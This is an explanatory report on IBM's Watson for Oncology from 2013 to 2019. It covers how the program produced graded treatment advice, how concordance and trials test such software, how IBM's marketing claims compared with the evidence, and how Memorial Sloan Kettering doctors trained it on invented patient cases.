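# IBM Watson for Oncology: what was claimed and what hospitals found, 2013 to 2019

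## What Watson for Oncology was and how such a system can be tested

Watson for Oncology was a program that IBM sold to hospitals from the mid-2010s to advise doctors on cancer treatment. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the program returned a list of possible treatments in three grades, with medical articles attached. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York trained the program. IBM also worked with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never went into clinical use.

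### From a quiz show to cancer

Watson for Oncology took its name from Watson, an earlier IBM computer system. In February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in a three-day contest. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* describes how the system worked. A team led by the computer scientist David Ferrucci spent five years building it. It had no internet connection and drew on stored copies of Wikipedia, encyclopedias, dictionaries, novels and plays. For each clue, hundreds of algorithms ran at once, proposed answers and scored the evidence for each one. The more algorithms independently reached the same answer, the higher the system's confidence score. If the score was high enough, the machine pressed the buzzer. The process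 took about three seconds. When the system wrongly answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, it displayed the answer with five question marks because its confidence was low. Search engines of the time returned a list of documents, while Watson gave an answer and an estimate of how likely it was to be right, which helps explain why people thought doctors could use it.

IBM had considered health care as a use for Watson before the *Jeopardy!* contest. A slide in *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010) listed it among the businesses that might use the technology. The day after the final, IBM announced a medical partnership with the speech recognition company Nuance, according to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*. Columbia University Medical Center and the University of Maryland School of Medicine would supply the clinical expertise. In September 2011, the health insurer WellPoint signed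 Watson's first commercial contract, according to *IBM putting Watson to work in health insurance* (Fitzgerald, 2011).

By 2017 IBM valued the market at $200 billion over the next several years, second only to financial services, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT. The timing also suited IBM. Federal rules had made electronic medical records nearly universal in the US, and computers could now read journals and research databases directly, according to IEEE Spectrum's 2015 article *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

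The quiz-playing program was of no use in a clinic, because engineers had tuned it for one game. Mike Barborak, a Watson software engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that when a patient with hundreds of pages of records asks what is wrong with him, that is not "a good question for Watson to answer." "Watson" became a brand for a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for each task, so the 2011 quiz victory was no evidence of how well the cancer product worked.

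Cancer looked suitable partly because so much was being written about it. WellPoint said in *New offerings will use IBM's Watson technology to assist physicians* (2011) that medical information was doubling every five years and growing fastest in cancer care. WellPoint had a product to promote, but oncologists did have a lot to search. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) lists the sources an oncologist may need for a single decision: scores of journals, national guidelines, subscription websites, trial registries and the treatment rules of hospitals and insurers. Advice could also change quickly. Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who led the training at MSK, told STAT that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body) had changed worldwide within a week of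 one conference presentation.

Specialists were also scarce. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and few doctors know more than a handful of them well. When Memorial Sloan Kettering and IBM announced their collaboration in March 2012, Kris noted that 85 percent of cancer patients are treated outside specialist centers, and that new developments can take years to reach them there. The shortage was often worse outside the US. John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, described the ratio of oncologists to patients abroad as "far inferior" in The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*.

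### What the user saw

Using the program began with entering the patient's data. For a breast cancer patient, this included age, tumor size, the number of lymph nodes with cancer in them, earlier treatments, other illnesses and the results of laboratory tests on the tumor. If the hospital paid to connect the program to its electronic records, which was expensive, the program could extract some of this data, but a clinician had to check it. At hospitals without the connection, someone typed the data in. At one Florida hospital that STAT visited, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering data and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson."

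Fortune (2016) watched a demonstration with an invented patient who had a breast tumor 7.4 centimeters across. The doctor's first step was to confirm that the patient's details were right. The treatments then appeared in colored groups, which McNamara and colleagues define as follows:

- **Recommended (green):** the approach that MSK preferred.
- **For consideration (orange):** alternatives with evidence behind them.
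- **Not recommended (red):** alternatives that might be unacceptable for this patient.

The program presented each treatment with journal articles and information on side effects from clinical trials. The articles supported the treatment in general but did not explain why the program had chosen it for a particular patient. The grades came from the program's training by MSK doctors, not from the articles.

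In 2017 hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, according to Deborah DiSanzo, who then ran IBM's Watson Health division. Consulting sometimes cost extra. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports that by July 2018 the program covered 13 cancers and IBM put the number of hospitals using it at 230.

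Watson for Oncology was clinical decision support software, which gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. A simple example is a warning that two prescribed drugs interact badly. Watson for Oncology was far more ambitious because it advised on cancer treatment, a decision that many hospitals do not leave to a single specialist.

A tumor board is a meeting at which surgeons, radiation oncologists, drug treatment specialists and others agree on a plan for each patient. Many papers call it a multidisciplinary team. The board at Manipal Hospitals in India consisted of 12 to 15 oncologists who met every week, according to ecancer. Boards and individual doctors rely on written guidelines, and the best known in the US come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centers. NCCN guidelines list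 the acceptable treatments for each type and stage of cancer, often several for the same situation. Other countries have their own guidelines, which sometimes differ from the American ones.

### Agreement with doctors

Researchers can test such a program in several ways. The simplest is to check whether its advice agrees with what doctors chose. They can also check whether the advice agrees with guidelines, whether doctors change their decisions after seeing it, and whether patients do better as a result. Each successive test takes more time and money and measures something closer to what patients care about.

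Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology uses the weakest kind of test. Researchers select a set of patients, record the treatment that the doctors or the tumor board chose, enter the same patients into the program and compare its advice with those choices. The result, called concordance, is the share of cases that match under a stated rule for what counts as a match.

The result depends heavily on the rule. In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests the program on ten patients and looks up which grade the program gave to the treatment each patient's doctors had chosen.

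| Patients | Grade of the doctors' choice | Matches if only "recommended" counts | Matches if "for consideration" counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Recommended | 5 | 5 |
| F, G, H | For consideration | 0 | 3 |
| I | Not recommended | 0 | 0 |
| J | None (the program does not cover this type of tumor) | 0 | 0 |
| **Concordance** | | **5 of 10, or 50%** | **8 of 10, or 80%** |

The program gave the same advice in both columns. If the researchers also drop patient J because the program does not cover that patient's tumor, the second figure rises again, to 8 of 9, or 89 percent.

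The looser rule has some merit because good oncologists often disagree. A physician writing in IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* describes asking trusted colleagues about a case and getting a handful of different but reasonable opinions. A program that lists the doctors' choice among its sound alternatives has not made a mistake. But Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that matching the doctors' choice to any treatment in the orange group is easier than matching it to the one recommended treatment, and the longer the orange list, the easier the match. If a patient had six plausible treatments, one green and three orange, a doctor who picked among the six by rolling a die would "agree" with the program 67 percent of the time. With only one orange option, the figure would be 33 percent. Coiera, who works in medical informatics, suggests that researchers report how far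 down the list the doctors' choice appears.

Even a strict concordance figure does not show who was right when the program and the doctors disagreed. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, said the design of one concordance study could not prove either the machine or the doctors right or wrong, though he thought the high agreement showed the system was useful. McNamara and colleagues compared the program's grades with the records of similar breast cancer patients at 30 US centers. In 19 percent of their test cases, the most common treatment was one that the program graded "not recommended." They took this as a sign that doctors need decision support. It could as easily mean that the program was too narrow, since their own breast cancer specialists chose "not recommended" treatments in 12 percent of the cases they reviewed.

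Agreement is useful as a first check, since few doctors would trust a program that kept contradicting experts. But a hospital's specialists would learn nothing about treatment from a program that always agreed with them. It could only help by saving them time, or by being used in hospitals that had no such specialists.

### From guidelines to patients' lives

Comparing the program's advice with guidelines avoids one weakness of concordance, which is that doctors at the test hospital may have unusual habits. Researchers can invent patients to fit each branch of a guideline, enter them and see whether the program recommends anything the guideline rules out. Guidelines rest partly on clinical trials, so a match is at least indirect evidence that the advice is sound. Guidelines help least in hard cases, such as when a first treatment has failed. There is then less evidence, experts disagree more,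 and a guideline may allow several options or offer little help in choosing.

To find out whether doctors act on the advice, which neither kind of agreement measures, researchers have to record what doctors would do before and after they see it. McNamara and colleagues did this with breast cancer cases from a hospital in New Jersey. Ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose a treatment for each case, looked at the program's output and chose again. They changed their minds in 39 percent of cases, and the share of their choices that the program graded green or orange rose from 75.5 to 95.3 percent. Breast cancer specialists changed their minds in 6.4 percent of cases.

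The advice therefore changed non-specialists' answers substantially, but it is harder to say whether it improved them, because the study judged the answers by the program's own grading. The version they used also displayed survival figures from a second company, Cota, for similar patients, and the effect of those figures cannot be separated from that of the grades. Employees of IBM and Cota co-wrote the study, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

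The highest level of testing measures patient outcomes such as survival, recurrence of the cancer, side effects and quality of life. An inexpensive way to study outcomes is to use old records to compare patients whose treatment matched the program's advice with patients whose treatment did not. This comparison can be distorted by confounding, a misleading link between two things that arises because a third thing affects both. Doctors often give frail patients gentler treatment than the standard one, and frail patients die sooner anyway, so patients whose treatment matched the advice could live longer even if the advice were worthless. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning patients or hospitals by chance to care with or without the program, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else.

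Such a trial would have needed to be very large. If a hospital's doctors already agree with the program in 80 of 100 cases, the treatment can change only for the other 20 patients. If the doctors change their minds in 5 of these cases, and the new treatment helps 2 patients and harms 1, the net gain is one patient in 100. Coiera asks for this kind of figure, the number of patients whose cases the program must process for one of them to benefit. To detect a gain of that size, such as a rise in survival from 70 to 71 percent, a trial would need about 33,000 patients in each group under the usual statistical conventions. The gain might be much larger in a hospital without cancer specialists, and a smaller trial would then be enough.

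People disagreed about whether IBM should have run a trial before selling the product. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher, told STAT that regulators in the US and South Korea did not require one. Norden thought the demand was misplaced and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, argued that a company should have to prove safety and efficacy first. The parachute comparison is poor because almost everyone who jumps without one dies, which makes the effect clear without a trial. A cancer patient without Watson still has a doctor, so the program's effect could be small or even harmful. In June 2017, when the product was already in hospitals in several countries, The ASCO Post noted that no published study had yet shown an effect on doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes.

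### Timeline, 2011 to 2019

- **February 2011:** Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, and IBM announces its first medical partnership.
- **September 2011:** WellPoint signs a contract with IBM.
- **March 2012:** IBM and MSK announce their collaboration.
- **2012:** MD Anderson begins work with IBM on its own system.
- **February 2013:** IBM, WellPoint and MSK launch the first commercial Watson products, in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*.
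- **2015:** IBM announces the Watson Health division, with cancer as a main focus, according to KMWorld.
- **December 2016:** Manipal Hospitals presents its concordance study at a conference in San Antonio.
- **February 2017:** MD Anderson's break with IBM becomes public.
- **June 2017:** IBM presents five Watson studies at the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology.
- **September 2017:** STAT publishes its investigation of Watson for Oncology.
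- **February 2018:** The Manipal study appears in a journal as Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*.
- **July 2018:** STAT reports on internal IBM documents about the product.
- **April 2019:** IEEE Spectrum publishes Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*.
- **September 2019:** McNamara and colleagues publish their study of changed decisions.

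## What IBM and its partners said the system could do

On February 8, 2013, IBM, WellPoint and MSK announced the first commercial Watson products in a joint press release. One was a cancer adviser called Interactive Care Insights for Oncology, the forerunner of Watson for Oncology. The other two helped an insurer review requests for treatment. Over the next five years IBM made five main claims for the cancer product: that it had read the medical literature, that it had learned from patient records, that it had found new treatments, that doctors valued it, and that experts had validated it. The first two claims were already in the 2013 press release.

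### The February 2013 release

In the release on Memorial Sloan Kettering's website, the partners wrote that Watson had "ingested" more than 600,000 items of medical evidence and two million pages from clinical trials and 42 journals. They said it had "the power to sift through 1.5 million patient records," including patients' outcomes, and could offer doctors treatment options in seconds. They also said the hospital's staff were training it, "starting with 1,500 lung cancer cases."

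Training began with 1,500 patient cases, a thousandth of the 1.5 million patient records the computer could search. The partners did not write that Watson had searched those records or learned from them. But the sentence about the 1.5 million records came right after the one about what Watson had ingested, and it ended by mentioning treatment options for doctors. A hurried reader would easily conclude that the advice drew on the histories of 1.5 million people.

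Even the smaller number, 1,500 cases, is uncertain. *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially* (Fitzgerald, 2013) reports that Manoj Saxena, the IBM general manager in charge of Watson, said these cases came from MSK's records. Later that year, MSK, IBM and WellPoint described the lung cancer prototype in a conference abstract, *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013). They had trained the first models on 525 anonymized patients and 420 "manufactured" ones, so nearly half of the 945 cases were invented. The two counts may belong to different stages of the work. For the insurance tools, the release listed 25,000 test scenarios separately from 1,500 real cases, and also gave the nurses' training time as 14,700 hours. It did not separate test scenarios from real cases for the cancer adviser.

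The partners were more careful about what the product would achieve. They "expected" it to "assist" medical professionals by "helping to identify" treatment options. Oncologists at two medical groups, one in Maine and one in Westchester County, New York, were about to begin testing it, so the partners announced a commercial product before its first outside users had tried it. The release closed with the legal disclaimer that US companies attach to predictions, warning readers not to place "undue reliance" on forward-looking statements, which it identified by words such as "expect," "will" and "may." The disclaimer did not cover the statements about what Watson had already ingested or could already search.

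### Reading the literature and learning from patients

By December 2015, the literature Watson for Oncology had taken in had grown to nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Ahuja, 2019). Ahuja adds that it took in about 10,000 new articles a month, but his source, The ASCO Post, gave that figure in a passage about a different product, Watson for Drug Discovery.

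The page counts were a poor guide to the quality of Watson's advice because, as Ahuja also cautions, the advice came from MSK's doctors and not from the text the program processed. Another ten million pages would have given the program more to cite but would not have changed its recommendations.

The claims about patient records mattered more, because a program trained on the outcomes of thousands of patients might reveal that one treatment worked better than another even if no doctor had seen the pattern, while a program trained by a few doctors could only pass on their views. IBM's product page of February 15, 2017 described the software as comparing a patient's data with "thousands of historical cases," according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Around May 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president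 whose division included Watson, said at an IBM event that the software "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results." By July 2017, however, the training set for each of eight cancers consisted of between 106 and 635 cases that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had invented.

MSK told STAT that the developers first used real historical cases and that IBM then decided invented ones were better suited to the job. The 2013 statements were therefore more accurate than Kelly's, which came after the change. Kelly also said it was critical for everyone involved to know "what the data was that it was trained on."

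Doctors abroad complained that a program trained at one New York hospital would be biased toward that hospital's habits. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, replied that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," in the 2017 STAT investigation that Scientific American reprinted. Her argument would have been reasonable if the recommendations had come from the data, though even a very large set of records from one hospital would still reflect how that hospital treats patients. IBM later said that she had been talking about Watson in general.

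### New treatments

An IBM sales representative told customers that the program could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, according to the same investigation. Samuel Nussbaum, WellPoint's chief medical officer, had made a similar claim in June 2013, saying that Watson had already proposed a treatment more likely to succeed than a leading oncologist's first choice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013). The article gives no details of the patient, the treatment or the result, so nobody could check the claim.

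IBM had better evidence that a separate product, Watson for Genomics, produced new findings. That program took a list of the mutations in a patient's tumor and searched for drugs and clinical trials aimed at them, a task in which reading many papers helps. The University of North Carolina compared the program with its own experts on 1,000 past cases. The ASCO Post reported that in about 300 of them, the program found something potentially useful that the experts had not identified. The difference came from seven or eight genes for which the experts had missed a paper or an open trial.

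IBM's executives named the right product when they cited this result. DiSanzo (2016), in *Watson Brings the Promise of Precision Medicine to the Fight Against Cancer*, put the share at 30 percent of patients and credited Watson for Genomics. Kelly also credited Watson for Genomics, with a figure of 32 percent, in a 2018 reply to critics that appears in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*. The two products were easy to confuse because both carried the Watson name. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* presented the North Carolina test as a sign of how good Watson was at "playing doctor."

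Watson for Oncology could not have produced such a result, because it graded treatments the way MSK's doctors had trained it to. Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy health chief, said the goal was for a later version to suggest promising new treatments automatically, and called the work "really hard and nuanced."

### Ninety percent against fifty

In February 2013 Nussbaum said that Watson could help doctors make accurate treatment decisions 90 percent of the time, compared with an existing rate of 50 percent in hospitals, according to SiliconANGLE's *Paging Dr. Watson! IBM Puts Its AI to Work in Healthcare* (2013). The launch release did not include these figures. Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson’s open for healthcare business, claiming 90% accuracy*, which relies on a Forbes article, applies them only to treatment decisions in lung cancer. Some people still repeat a third version, that Watson diagnosed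 lung cancer correctly 90 percent of the time and doctors 50 percent. This version is wrong, because the product suggested treatments for people whose doctors had already diagnosed lung cancer.

No published study supports any of the three versions. Such a figure would have required a set of patients, an independently agreed right answer for each one, and answers from both Watson and ordinary doctors. *Beyond Jeopardy!*, the partners' own account of the prototype from that year, reports that the prototype's accuracy was improving and that all its treatment plans followed guidelines, but does not compare the prototype with doctors.

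Nussbaum's 50 percent may have come from research on American medicine as a whole. At an IBM conference in June 2013, he said studies showed that patients got the right treatment 55 percent of the time, and he compared a visit to the doctor to flipping a coin. If the 50 percent came from that research, he was comparing a figure for one program and one disease with an average for all of medicine.

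Two years later, Mark Kris and his colleagues at MSK tested the program on lung cancer. *Assessing The Performance Of Watson For Oncology, A Decision Support System* (2015) describes the test, which used 20 recent patients of two of the hospital's specialists. The ASCO Post puts the program's agreement with MSK's doctors in lung cancer at 50 percent. In 16 advanced cases, the program graded 88 percent of the treatments patients received as green or orange. These figures measure agreement, so they do not directly contradict a claim about accuracy. But a program that chose the right treatment nine times in ten should have matched the specialists who trained it more than half the time, unless those specialists were often wrong or several treatments were equally good.

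### Satisfied doctors and a validated product

DiSanzo told STAT in June 2017 that "physicians like it" and that if she took the program away she would "have a revolt." That same month, Norden presented customers' harsh complaints about the program to colleagues inside IBM.

When STAT published its first investigation in September 2017, IBM responded with a fact sheet citing the number of hospitals using the program, the agreement studies, the thousands of cases processed and testimonials from patients and doctors. IBM concluded that there was "no question that we are having a positive impact" on cancer care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes 'Get the Facts' webpage after STAT investigation*. None of this shows that any patient did better because of the program. Kris, who led the training at MSK, expected the technology to become indispensable, but told The ASCO Post,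 "I can't give you a clinical trial result yet." He could report only "a perception that Watson is improving patient care."

IBM also told STAT that cancer specialists at MSK had validated the program before hospitals began using it. MSK's specialists were well qualified to judge cancer treatment, but they had also written the program's advice. They could confirm that the program reproduced that advice, which is a sensible check on software, but not that the advice suited patients in Bangkok or Florida.

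Agreement studies at other hospitals came closer to an outside test, and IBM relied on them heavily. Norden wrote in IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* that the program had agreed with the tumor board at Manipal Hospitals in 90 percent of breast cancer cases, and he called the results "compelling." For metastatic breast cancer, agreement fell to 45 percent. "Watson wasn't wrong," he wrote, because the doctors had often overridden sound advice to suit a patient's circumstances. That may be true of many cases, but no result could count against the program if every disagreement is explained this way while agreement is taken as proof that it is right.

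By August 2018 Kelly was claiming more than agreement with doctors. He wrote that IBM had first asked whether Watson could help oncologists make better decisions, and that the answer had repeatedly been "a resounding 'yes,'" in both peer-reviewed research and user feedback. But most of the research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors, which could not show that anyone's decisions had improved.

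### How many hospitals and patients

IBM's adoption figures rose quickly, but they did not always cover the same products. In a July 2018 statement quoted by Morris (2018) in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, the company said 230 hospitals used its "oncology and genomics offerings." STAT and Advisory Board attributed the same figure to Watson for Oncology alone. Kelly's post a few weeks later shows that the number covered three products: Watson for Oncology, Watson for Genomics and a program that matched patients with clinical trials.

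| Date | IBM's figure | Products covered | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | More than 30 hospitals and health systems | Watson for Oncology | IBM |
| June 2017 | 55 organizations | "Watson," not specified further | IBM |
| September 2017 | More than 50 hospitals, 14,000 people | Watson for Oncology | Becker's Hospital Review |
| July 2018 | 230 hospitals, 84,000 patients | Oncology and genomics products | Morris |
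| August 2018 | 230 hospitals and health organizations, 84,000 patients | All three cancer products | Healthcare Innovation |

The patient numbers are hard to compare for the same reason. IBM said that 84,000 was nearly double the total at the end of 2017, so the 2017 total was a little above 42,000. Watson for Oncology's patient count would have had to triple in under four months to reach that total alone, so the later totals probably included patients of the other two products. Neither 2018 statement broke down the 84,000 by product, although Kelly mentioned nearly 3,000 military veterans whose doctors had used Watson for Genomics.

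The 50 or so hospitals counted as using Watson for Oncology in September 2017 had agreements with IBM or with a company acting for it, but some gave the program a large role while others kept it in the background. Only two were in the United States. The totals also did not reflect cutbacks by customers. In August 2018 the Wall Street Journal found that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had halted or shrunk cancer projects involving Watson, according to WRAL TechWire.

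### What customers believed

IBM's television advertisements, which reached far more people than its press releases, showed Watson with Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and the actor Jon Hamm. Next Avenue described Watson "bantering" with Williams and Dylan, and asked whether readers would like to see "him" in their doctor's office. The advertisements promoted the whole Watson brand, which IBM was also selling to banks and manufacturers, and made a collection of separate programs look like one clever machine. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT that the company had "turned the marketing engine loose" without controlling how it built the product.

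Some of the people using Watson for Oncology misunderstood where its advice came from. K. Adam Lee, the medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, said the staff told patients that it was like another consultation, "but it's a worldwide consultation." Kerri Ward, an oncology nurse there, agreed that it was "really worldwide" and mentioned 300 journals, textbooks and a national clinical database, with MSK supplying the clinical information. Robert Garrett ran Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group using a version of the program. He believed its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

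Staff at Jupiter passed this claim on to patients. A patient who hears that a worldwide consultation supports the plan has reason to feel reassured and less reason to ask for a second opinion. The system's advice actually came from a few specialists in New York. Nigam Shah, who studies medical data at Stanford, told STAT that people were led to think they were getting the consensus of "the entire brain trust of Sloan Kettering," when only a small part of the hospital's staff had contributed.

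Similar descriptions appeared in medical journals. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, by Chinese hospital researchers, said the program could acquire much of its knowledge by "reading" the literature, treatment protocols and patient charts. It mentioned test cases and MSK's experts only after describing this reading. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, by a second Chinese team, gave much the same account and credited it to the published Manipal study.

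### Whether the press did the inflating

IBM and its partners made many careful statements about Watson. Saxena told Fitzgerald in 2013 that "Watson is not making the decisions." Norden called it "a complement to an oncologist, not a replacement." MSK's own description, quoted by Science-Based Medicine, was accurate on the most important point, that its staff were training the system to draw on "our specialists' decades of experience and research." But TOP500, a website about supercomputers, ran an article headlined "Watson Proving Better Than Doctors in Diagnosing Cancer." Its writer noted the official line that Watson only assisted doctors, then suggested that it might have a much larger role. Kris complained to STAT about the same kind of enthusiasm, saying, "All they want to hear is that Watson is the answer."

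Some press coverage was less credulous, however. American Medical News' *IBM’s Watson supercomputer finally ready for health care debut* (2013) repeated the figures for medical evidence and pages of text, but left out the 1.5 million patient records and reported that two practices would test the product before anyone else could have it. Some of the largest claims came from the companies themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM’s Watson supercomputer to give instant medical diagnoses* (2011) reported that IBM and WellPoint executives were already saying Watson could produce diagnoses almost instantly. The 90 percent figure came from WellPoint's chief medical officer. MD Anderson made similarly large promises for its own Watson project in October 2013. When Kelly and DiSanzo accused the media of distortion in August 2018, they were answering critical articles, not correcting earlier praise.

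In *The Shaming of Watson*, Joel Selanikio defended the program but conceded that IBM had "hyped it relentlessly." He still thought it was a remarkable achievement for a computer to usually give the same advice as a highly trained oncologist. But IBM's careful wording was mostly about who made the final decision, and the staff at Jupiter already knew that they made it themselves. They were mistaken about where the advice came from, and on that subject DiSanzo and Kelly were as misleading as the headlines.

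## How Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors trained the system

By 2017, Watson for Oncology based its advice on patient cases that doctors at MSK wrote and graded by hand. This method was much simpler than the one IBM and the hospital had planned. In 2012 they agreed to build an "outcome and evidence-based" system that would draw on a patient's details, molecular data, past cancer cases, guidelines and published research, according to BioCentury's *IBM Corp., Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center deal*.

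### From answering questions to studying cases

Watson was first meant to handle a patient's case much like a *Jeopardy!* clue. A doctor would ask a question, and Watson would rank possible answers using millions of pages of stored text, according to InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School*. As on the quiz show, it would give each answer a confidence level, which David Gondek of IBM thought especially important in medicine, according to Scientific American's *It's Your Virtual Assistant, Doc. Who Is Watson?* *Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013), which Gondek helped write, proposed a clinical adviser built on DeepQA, the question-answering technology Watson used on the show, and described the steps needed to adapt it to a new field.

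In The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology*, Mark Kris gave an example of what he hoped Watson would do. Doctors give erlotinib to lung cancer patients whose tumors have mutations in the EGFR gene. Researchers had recently reported that the drug does not work against one rare type of EGFR mutation, for which chemotherapy is better. Kris said that no one could expect every oncologist to know this, but that Watson could look for such exceptions and match them to patients.

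*Clinical decision support systems for improving diagnostic accuracy and achieving precision medicine*, a 2015 review, uses diabetes to illustrate the difficulty of weighing medical sources. A computer has to decide how much weight to give a textbook statement against a recent article, and what to do when they conflict. One solution, according to the review, was to train Watson "through experience," by entering scenarios. Kris later described a related problem to IEEE Spectrum, in a remark quoted by Dark Daily, saying that the information that leads physicians to change their care "may not be the major point of the study." For example, an oncologist might stop using a drug in older patients because of a side effect mentioned late in an article whose main result is about average survival.

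Patient records were also harder to use than IBM had expected. Ari Caroline, who worked on the project at MSK until about 2014, recalls in Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed* that IBM wanted "a lot of data" and time with clinicians. But doctors had written much of the important information in free-text notes. In breast cancer, the diagnosis code often showed how far the disease had spread, but the choice of treatment depended on whether the tumor was positive for a marker called HER2, which appeared only in the notes. When the team tried Watson on patient records, Watson recommended treatments even when it lacked the information to do so, and Caroline says it was "frequently wrong." Caroline left the project on bad terms with IBM, but MSK's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, described the records similarly in 2018, when she told STAT why the hospital had hired the data company Cota to analyze them.

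The lung cancer prototype that MSK, IBM and WellPoint described in *Beyond Jeopardy!* in 2013 combined the two approaches. The software still read medical text and extracted facts about each patient, but the developers judged its treatment options against MSK's expertise, past cases and published evidence. Where guidelines were not detailed enough for a patient, they used MSK's practice. In 11 percent of cases, for instance, doctors needed to treat a dangerous metastasis before starting the treatment in the guidelines. Two years later, in *Assessing The Performance Of Watson For Oncology, A Decision Support System*, Kris and his colleagues wrote that the recommendations were consistent with guidelines and evidence "as reflected in MSK's practice and historical cases," which meant that the program now received the evidence through the choices of MSK's doctors.

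### From graded cases to advice

Each case listed facts about a patient, which the developers called attributes. Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein reported in 2014 that an early version used about 20 of them. Six oncologists from MSK's regional network, none of whom had helped train the program, tried it for first treatments of breast and colorectal cancer. They found some attributes irrelevant and said entering a case took too long.

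A later Chinese study, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, lists the information users entered, including the stage of the cancer, symptoms, laboratory results, scans, earlier treatment and performance status (how well a patient copes with everyday activities). Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, found that the program needed only 13 facts for the narrower question of whether to advise chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. Eight of these also appeared in the Dutch guidelines. The other five were serious liver disease, serious kidney disease, performance status, whether the surgeon had left cancer at the edges of the cut, and whether the tumor had grown into nerves.

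MSK's doctors and IBM's engineers trained the program in rounds. They wrote cases, and the doctors decided which treatments suited each one. The program then produced treatment options for test cases, the doctors scored them, and the engineers used the scores to correct the program. McNamara and colleagues report that the team worked through more than 550 test cases for breast cancer.

The program then had to advise on patients who matched none of the cases exactly. The table shows a much simplified, hypothetical training set for chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery.

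| Invented patient | Two drugs, including oxaliplatin | One drug | No chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I, otherwise healthy | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |
| Stage III, otherwise healthy | Recommended | For consideration | Not recommended |
| Stage III, cannot take oxaliplatin | Not recommended | Recommended | For consideration |

From these three cases, software could learn that stage matters and that some patients cannot take oxaliplatin. It could then use the second row to advise on a healthy stage III patient of any age. But the table doesn't cover an 82-year-old with mild kidney disease. Without another case or a rule for such patients, the software would give her the same recommendation as the healthy patient.

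IBM did not publish how the real program performed this step, and outsiders' descriptions differ. Keikes and colleagues call it a neural network, a type of software that learns patterns from examples. Caroline remembers IBM's engineers correcting errors by adjusting "rules-based algorithms." *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of cancer decision software, describes it as a store of expert knowledge with limited machine learning. These accounts are partly compatible, because a product can rank treatments by learned patterns and also use hand-written rules to block dangerous ones.

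Because of this secrecy, Watson's users could not tell whether it took a patient's age into account, or whether that had changed in the latest version. Keikes and colleagues compare the program with Oncoguide, a set of decision trees that follow the Dutch guidelines. Oncoguide ignores age, but doctors know this and can allow for it.

The program also gave no recommendations for some cases. For lung cancer, these included patients with isolated metastatic tumors, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*. In a Beijing study, *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, the program did not support 15 of 165 lung cancer cases. The researchers suspected that these cases were too complicated, with too little evidence and too few training cases for similar patients. Giving no recommendation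 was safer than guessing, as the early version had done, but it left doctors without advice on some of their hardest cases.

### Why the patients were invented

In an internal presentation in July 2017, Andrew Norden called the invented patients synthetic cases. Lung cancer had the most, with 635, and ovarian cancer the fewest, with 106. Norden wrote that one or two doctors had trained the program for each cancer, and that the number of cases had been "determined without statistical input."

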